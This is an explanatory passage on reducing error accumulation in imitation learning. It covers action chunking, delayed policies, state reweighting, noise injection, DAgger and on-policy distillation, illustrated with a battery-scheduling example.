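With *action chunking*, a policy predicts the next k actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before taking another observation. Training needs only the log, because it contains the expert's next k actions after each recorded state. For the battery, a chunk of 24 hourly actions is a schedule for the next day.

A copied policy can drift less if it observes the state less often. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues' explanation is that the policy may react wrongly to a deviation from the expert's path, because the log contains few deviations, and each new observation lets it react wrongly again. Suppose a deviation shrinks by 20% per step if the policy doesn't react to it, but the policy's reaction adds 0.3 times the deviation it observes. If it observes the state at every step, the deviation grows by 10% per step, because 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

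Now suppose the clone plans k steps at once and expects the deviation to shrink by 20% per step. Its planned reactions are then 0.3, 0.24, 0.192 and so on, times the deviation it saw at the start. By the end of the chunk, the deviation has changed by a factor of

$$0.8^{k-1}(0.8 + 0.3k)$$

| Steps | Factor with one chunk | Factor with a new look at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.09 | 1.33 |
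| 5 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 2.59 |

Chunks of up to four steps still enlarge the deviation, while longer ones shrink it. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a more general result for systems in which deviations fade on their own at a rate ρ per step. It also requires that the planned actions would keep the system stable if it responded as the policy implicitly expects. Under these conditions, chunks longer than roughly log(c)/log(1/ρ) keep the total squared error within a fixed multiple of the clone's error on the expert's runs, regardless of the horizon. Here c combines several constants of the system and the policy. For c = 10, this length is about 10 steps if ρ is 0.8 and 45 if ρ is 0.95. The policy has to carry out the chunk, because predicting many actions and using only the first does not give the same protection.

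The experiments support this. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate, while training the policy to predict further ahead mattered less. But chunking severely hurt performance on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with no low-level controller to steady it between observations.

### Whether errors fade during a chunk

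Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability assumption in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged and measured the distance from the undisturbed run. A state counted as stable if the distance clearly shrank at a rate that would at least halve it over the measured period, and as unstable if it clearly grew at a rate that would at least double it.

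Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of the states in any task were stable, and 3% to 31% were unstable. The rest changed too little or too irregularly to classify. Over eight steps, 40% to 85% were unstable. The distance typically grew during the first few steps and then levelled off, so a short chunk can end while its error is still growing.

Under the theory, the deviation can rise at first but should then fade, and Goyal rarely found that it did. One possible reason is that an arm that receives relative commands, such as "move one centimetre to the left", stays displaced after a wrong one. Having the policy look again and replan at every step after the disturbance did not reliably help either. Only 3 to 88 states per task were stable, compared with hundreds that weren't. Goyal disturbed a single action each time, so the experiment doesn't show how the errors of successive chunks add up or which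 chunk length works best.

### The dispute over why chunking works

Another explanation is that experts follow plans that span several steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people opening a drawer with a robot arm, who pause at the handle for several steps while the image hardly changes. A policy that sees only the current image can at best learn a probability of moving on, while a policy that plans a chunk of actions can learn how long to wait.

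To separate the possible causes, Lazzati and colleagues tested *delayed policies*, which choose one new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one and never commits to a sequence of actions. They also tested a version that picks the delay at random at every step. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best chunk length or delay.

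| Simulated tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a fixed delay was enough to replace chunking. In the other three tasks, it provided only part of chunking's benefit. Random delays provided most of the remaining benefit in Transport and Tool Hang, but only about a third of it in Square. On a real robot arm, random delays performed as well as or better than chunking in three tasks, with 50 runs per method in each.

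Lazzati and colleagues conclude that an old observation lets the policy reproduce pauses and, because it dates from before the policy's latest mistakes, is more like the expert's states. They prove that in the worst case, for smooth systems without randomness, both chunks and delays reduce the growth of the error from the order of 2ᴴ to (k + 1)^(H/k). With H = 100 steps and k = 50, this is a reduction from about 10³⁰ to 2,601. The result has a demanding condition, which is that the policy must be able to predict the expert's actions that far ahead.

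The proposed explanation for the benefit of random delays is that they act like an ensemble, because a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from many different earlier observations. Ensembles of separately trained policies improved results further, raising success in Transport from 12.6% to 41.5%.

Demonstrators' plans that span several steps can't fully explain why chunking helps. Across the Libero-90 tasks, chunking's advantage was only weakly related to how much an older observation improved predictions of the demonstrator's actions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues also found that chunking helped when the expert was a network that chose each action from the current state alone.

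Park and Levine tested both explanations in OCBench. Even with unlimited new demonstrations, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely on two tasks, while policies that chose actions in chunks of 25 did well. They then made the expert replan at every step, which removes long plans from the data. The gap shrank but did not disappear, so both long plans and accumulating errors probably contribute.

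In OCBench, random delays worked well but not as well as chunks. This may be because OCBench uses 50 control steps per second, while Lazzati and colleagues mostly used 15 to 20. At 50 to 60 steps per second, they also found that delays could not replace chunks unless the policy treated five consecutive actions as one.

Chunking may also reduce causal confusion. *BPP* (2026) reports that predicting longer chunks made policies with access to history rely less on misleading cues. One such cue is the previous action, which is a good guess for the next step but a poor one for the twentieth.

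The disadvantage of chunking is that the policy reacts slowly. If the battery policy fixes its schedule at midnight and the price for that evening collapses at noon, it still sells at the low price. A shortfall in the battery's charge also lasts until the policy corrects it, so a longer schedule only delays the correction. The company could compare chunk lengths by replaying recorded prices.

### Reweighting the log

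Even an expert's log may include some states less often than the expert meets them. Suppose the company's data recorder often fails in hot weather. Every recorded decision is the operator's, but summer is underrepresented, so a clone can make more mistakes in summer without raising its average training error much.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address this problem with a method called DrilDICE. It gives more weight to states where the clone does badly, retrains the clone with those weights, and repeats. In simplified form, the objective is

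$$\min_\pi \max_d\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\ell(\pi_E(s),\pi(s))\big] - \alpha\, D(d \,\|\, d_{\text{log}})$$

The inner maximum finds the state distribution d under which the clone disagrees with the expert most. The second term keeps d close to the distribution of states in the log, and α sets how strongly. Without further limits, the method could put nearly all the weight on a single difficult hour, so DrilDICE considers only distributions that some policy could produce. For example, a full battery at six in the evening can be common only if the hours in which it charges are common too. This calculation requires the log to include the state that followed each action.

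Seo and colleagues tested DrilDICE on simulated robots with distorted logs. Scores were scaled so that the expert gets 100. When 90% of the rows for a walking robot came from states near a typical one, cloning scored 30.4, DrilDICE scored 77.6, and a similar method without the restriction to achievable distributions scored 46.0. DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of 18 settings of this kind.

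DrilDICE can reduce the feedback gap if the clone's mistakes lead to states that are rare in the log, but it only reweights logged rows, so it can't add states that are missing. If the operator never had an empty battery at seven in the morning, the log has no row for that situation. When the log came mostly from the late part of each run, both methods failed on the half-cheetah, which scored 5.7 with DrilDICE and 2.4 with cloning. DrilDICE also assumes that the expert's actions are correct and that the system responds as before.

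### Lower-quality trajectories

Data from a less skilled policy can show what happens in states the expert doesn't visit. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) uses such data in a method called MILO. MILO needs a small set of expert decisions and a large set of transitions (state, action and next state) from a policy that may be much worse than the expert.

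MILO first trains several networks on the transitions to predict the next state. Where the networks disagree, their predictions are probably unreliable, so the method adds a penalty b. It then lets the policy practise inside this learned model and solves

$$\min_\pi \max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{runs of }\pi\text{ in the model}}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[f(s,a)\big]$$

The function f gives high values to states and actions that are more typical of the policy than of the expert. The policy reduces the difference by acting more like the expert, including after its own mistakes. The penalty keeps the policy out of regions the model hasn't learned, much as conservative value learning does in batch reinforcement learning.

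The lower-quality data must cover the expert's states and actions but need not cover others. With enough such data, the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the usual bound for cloning grows with the square of the horizon. Chang and colleagues tested MILO on a simulated humanoid, using 100 expert decisions and a million steps from a policy that earned 46% of the expert's return. MILO imitated the expert successfully. Cloning failed with the expert's decisions alone, and cloning both datasets together produced a poor policy.

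The energy company already knows how its battery responds, so it could train the policy on a simulated battery without first learning a model. The policy would learn to return to the charge levels the operator usually had. But the operator might have returned by a different route, so the policy could perform well and still choose different actions from the operator in the states it reaches.

Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, learn from lower-quality demonstrations with a method that doesn't need a model of the system. They train a classifier to estimate the probability d that a decision came from the expert, then clone all the data, weighting each decision by d/(1 − d). A decision with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with d = 0.2 gets 0.25. The policy learns a little from poor demonstrations in states where good ones are missing.

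The tests of RAIL added random noise to the states the policy observed. The table compares RAIL with cloning and two other methods. Stable BC uses the system's dynamics during training to make the policy more stable, and CCIL adds synthetic data from a learned model. The first column of scores comes from tests without noise, and the others come from tests with the strongest noise.

| Robot | Cloning, no noise | Cloning | Stable BC | CCIL | RAIL |
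|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95.0 | 10.5 | 47.0 | 53.7 | 62.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 92.4 | 6.0 | 19.5 | 42.4 | 49.6 |
| Walker2d | 109.3 | 1.3 | 24.4 | 22.7 | 48.6 |
| Ant | 92.9 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 38.7 |

Without noise, all four methods scored within about two points of one another on each robot. RAIL's advantage under noise comes partly from its additional data. The noise also disturbs the policy's observations regardless of how the policy acts, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's own mistakes. Yoon and Seo found that variety in the extra data mattered more than quality, since broad data that included random behaviour helped more than data from nearly expert policies alone.

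If expert data are scarce, the classifier may misjudge poor decisions and give them too much weight. The risk is higher in states the expert never visited, because the classifier has no expert action there for comparison.

### Synthetic recovery examples

A company that knows how its system responds to actions can create recovery examples without collecting more data. It shifts a recorded state slightly and calculates an action that leads back to the expert's path. Suppose the operator's battery went from 60% to 80% charge between four and five in the morning. The company could add a row with 50% charge at four and an action that charges the battery by 30 percentage points. Pomerleau's shifted road images were an early version of the same idea.

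This assumes that the expert would go straight back to the original path. The operator might instead wait for a cheaper hour, especially after a large deviation. If the expert is an optimisation program, the company can avoid guessing by rerunning it from the shifted charge.

When how the system responds is unknown, the method needs a learned model of those responses, such as the one CCIL uses. In Yoon and Seo's noise tests, CCIL raised the hopper's score from 10.5 to 53.7 while learning only from expert demonstrations. Errors in the model produce wrong recovery actions, and a model trained on the expert's runs is least reliable far from them.

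*Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) describes related methods used by developers of traffic simulators. CAT-K picks, from the model's K most likely next movements, the one that ends closest to the recorded path, and trains the model on movements that lead back to that path. RoaD runs the model many times and uses the runs that stay near the recording as new demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues point out that such methods draw the model towards what happened on one occasion and don't explicitly preserve the variety of real traffic. For example, if a driver could equally well have turned left or right, a model that always makes the recorded turn doesn't reproduce that driver's behaviour well.

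### Noise while the expert acts

If the company can still collect demonstrations, it can use noise injection to make them include recoveries from errors. A computer slightly alters the expert's actions before carrying them out. The expert sees the result and corrects it, and the log records the action the expert intended. DART (Laskey et al., 2017) adjusts the noise to resemble the learned policy's errors. This adjustment can take several rounds of data collection.

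Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues show that simpler noise can be enough. They record some expert runs without noise and others with random noise of a fixed size added to every action, then train one policy on both. They never need to run that policy during data collection. The method suits the problem because the noise enters through the actions, as the policy's mistakes do. Fast-growing deviations become large in the noisy runs, so the log contains the most examples of the expert correcting them.

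The guarantee assumes that the system responds smoothly and that the expert can bring it back after a disturbance. Under these assumptions, the clone's total error grows at most linearly with the horizon, whereas it can grow exponentially with ordinary expert data. The method also includes undisturbed runs because noisy runs can drift from the expert's usual path, and a policy trained only on noisy runs could be slightly wrong on that path.

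On the half-cheetah, the method performed about as well as DART and DAgger. Larger noise helped up to a point, and noise that changed each component of the action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 still helped. At that noise level, recording the altered actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic because the policy learned to copy the noise.

Small disturbances may never produce the states that matter. For example, changing the battery's power by 5% won't leave it empty in the morning. To see how the operator responds to an empty battery, the company could cancel overnight charging on a few randomly chosen nights and record what the operator does next. Neither approach is acceptable if the disturbance could hurt someone.

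### DAgger and human takeovers

DAgger looks for missing states by running the policy. Its loop is:

1. Train a policy on the expert's log.
2. Run the policy and save the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each saved state.
4. Add these states and actions to all earlier data, and train a new policy.
5. Return to step 2, and after several rounds keep the policy that does best in a test.

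Retraining on all the data, rather than only the newest round, keeps the policy from losing accuracy on ordinary states. Several rounds are necessary because each new policy makes different mistakes and so reaches different states.

In the earlier example of a 100-step run, teaching the policy to recover immediately would cut its average loss from 37 steps to one. But Chang and colleagues note that such methods can't guarantee success if the expert can't recover either.

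DAgger's early rounds can also waste effort. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise injection on a simulated humanoid, and they attribute this partly to the learned policies performing poorly. If the robot falls over immediately, many of the states collected are of it lying on the ground, which a competent policy would seldom visit.

People may also find the questions hard to answer. A battery operator can say "charge" when shown a table of prices, but few people can name the right angle for each joint of a robot arm from a photograph. In a *takeover*, a person instead watches the policy and takes control when it goes wrong, and the program adds the person's corrections to the training data. Because the person sees the effect of each correction, their actions are more natural than answers to isolated questions.

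The person supervising the policy has to take over early enough to prevent damage, but may notice a mistake only several steps after it happened. The corrections then teach the policy how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them. The training data should leave out the policy's actions just before the takeover, or label them as mistakes, because otherwise the new policy will copy them.

### On-policy distillation

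Language models face a similar problem, since every word a model writes becomes part of its next input. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have considered each word or part of a word. With x for the question and y for the student's answer, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

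where y with the subscript <t is everything the student has written so far. If the student chose a word with probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that word adds log 50, or 3.9. The method resembles DAgger with an expert that never tires and gives a full set of probabilities rather than one action. It requires access to those probabilities, so a collection of the teacher's finished answers isn't enough.

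Training on the student's own answers is not always better than training on recorded ones. In the number puzzle and mathematics experiments described earlier, recorded answers were enough when the student's network could represent the teacher's policy.

The objective can also make the student's behaviour less varied. Suppose the expert chooses two actions equally often and the student always chooses the first. The student's loss is only log 2, or about 0.69, whereas behaviour cloning would give it an infinite loss whenever the expert chose the second. A student that can't match the expert exactly may therefore learn only a few common behaviours.

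Hwang and colleagues adapted this kind of training to traffic simulation and added a term that rewards variety. They have no human driver to act as the teacher, so they use a frozen copy of the model trained on recorded traffic to evaluate runs that the new model generates in the simulator. Their model ranked first for realism in a public test of traffic simulators. The frozen copy was trained only on the log, so it can't show what a real driver would do in a situation the log doesn't resemble.

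### Why a closed record rules out some methods

DAgger, takeovers and on-policy distillation all need the expert's response to states that the policy reaches. If the operator retired after the second year, the company has no such responses. A simulator can generate a state such as an empty battery at seven in the morning, but not the operator's response to it. Labeling these states with the clone doesn't help, because the labels would only repeat the clone's own predictions. Noise injection is also impossible by then, because the operator's actions have to be disturbed while the data is being recorded.

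A closed record may still contain accidental disturbances. If a fault stopped the battery from charging on three nights, the operator's decisions on the following mornings are real examples of how to recover, and the company could give them more weight in training. It should first check that the operator wasn't following special instructions during the fault.

If the expert is a program, the company can run it again years later, provided it has the same version, the same settings and the information the program had at the time. The company can then apply DAgger to old price data as often as it likes.

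### The cost of asking again

Whether new answers are cheaper than new demonstrations depends on which mistakes the company wants to correct. Suppose it wants 50 examples of what the operator does when the battery is empty at seven in the morning. The battery is empty at that hour on one morning in 500 when the operator is in control, and on one in 20 when the policy is. A cancelled night of charging loses the company €50, and the operator needs two minutes to answer a question.

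| Method | Effort for 50 examples |
|---|---|
| More ordinary demonstrations | 25,000 days of operation |
| Cancelled overnight charging | 50 nights and €2,500 |
| DAgger with a simulated battery | 1,000 simulated days and 100 minutes of the operator's time |

If the policy mainly makes mistakes in states that the operator meets every day, collecting more logs takes less effort than asking the operator for answers. Another month of normal operation adds about 720 decisions with almost no extra work, because the operator has to run the battery anyway. Asking the operator for that many answers would take 24 hours of their time.

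On a real robot, running the policy also takes time, and someone has to supervise the runs and put the objects back. A demonstration with injected noise takes about as long as an ordinary one and needs no learned policy, so noise injection is attractive wherever small disturbances are safe. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues leave open how much querying the expert further would help once the demonstrations include noise. A company could test this by using half of its remaining expert time for demonstrations with injected noise, then using the other half for DAgger only if the resulting policy still reaches states it can't handle.
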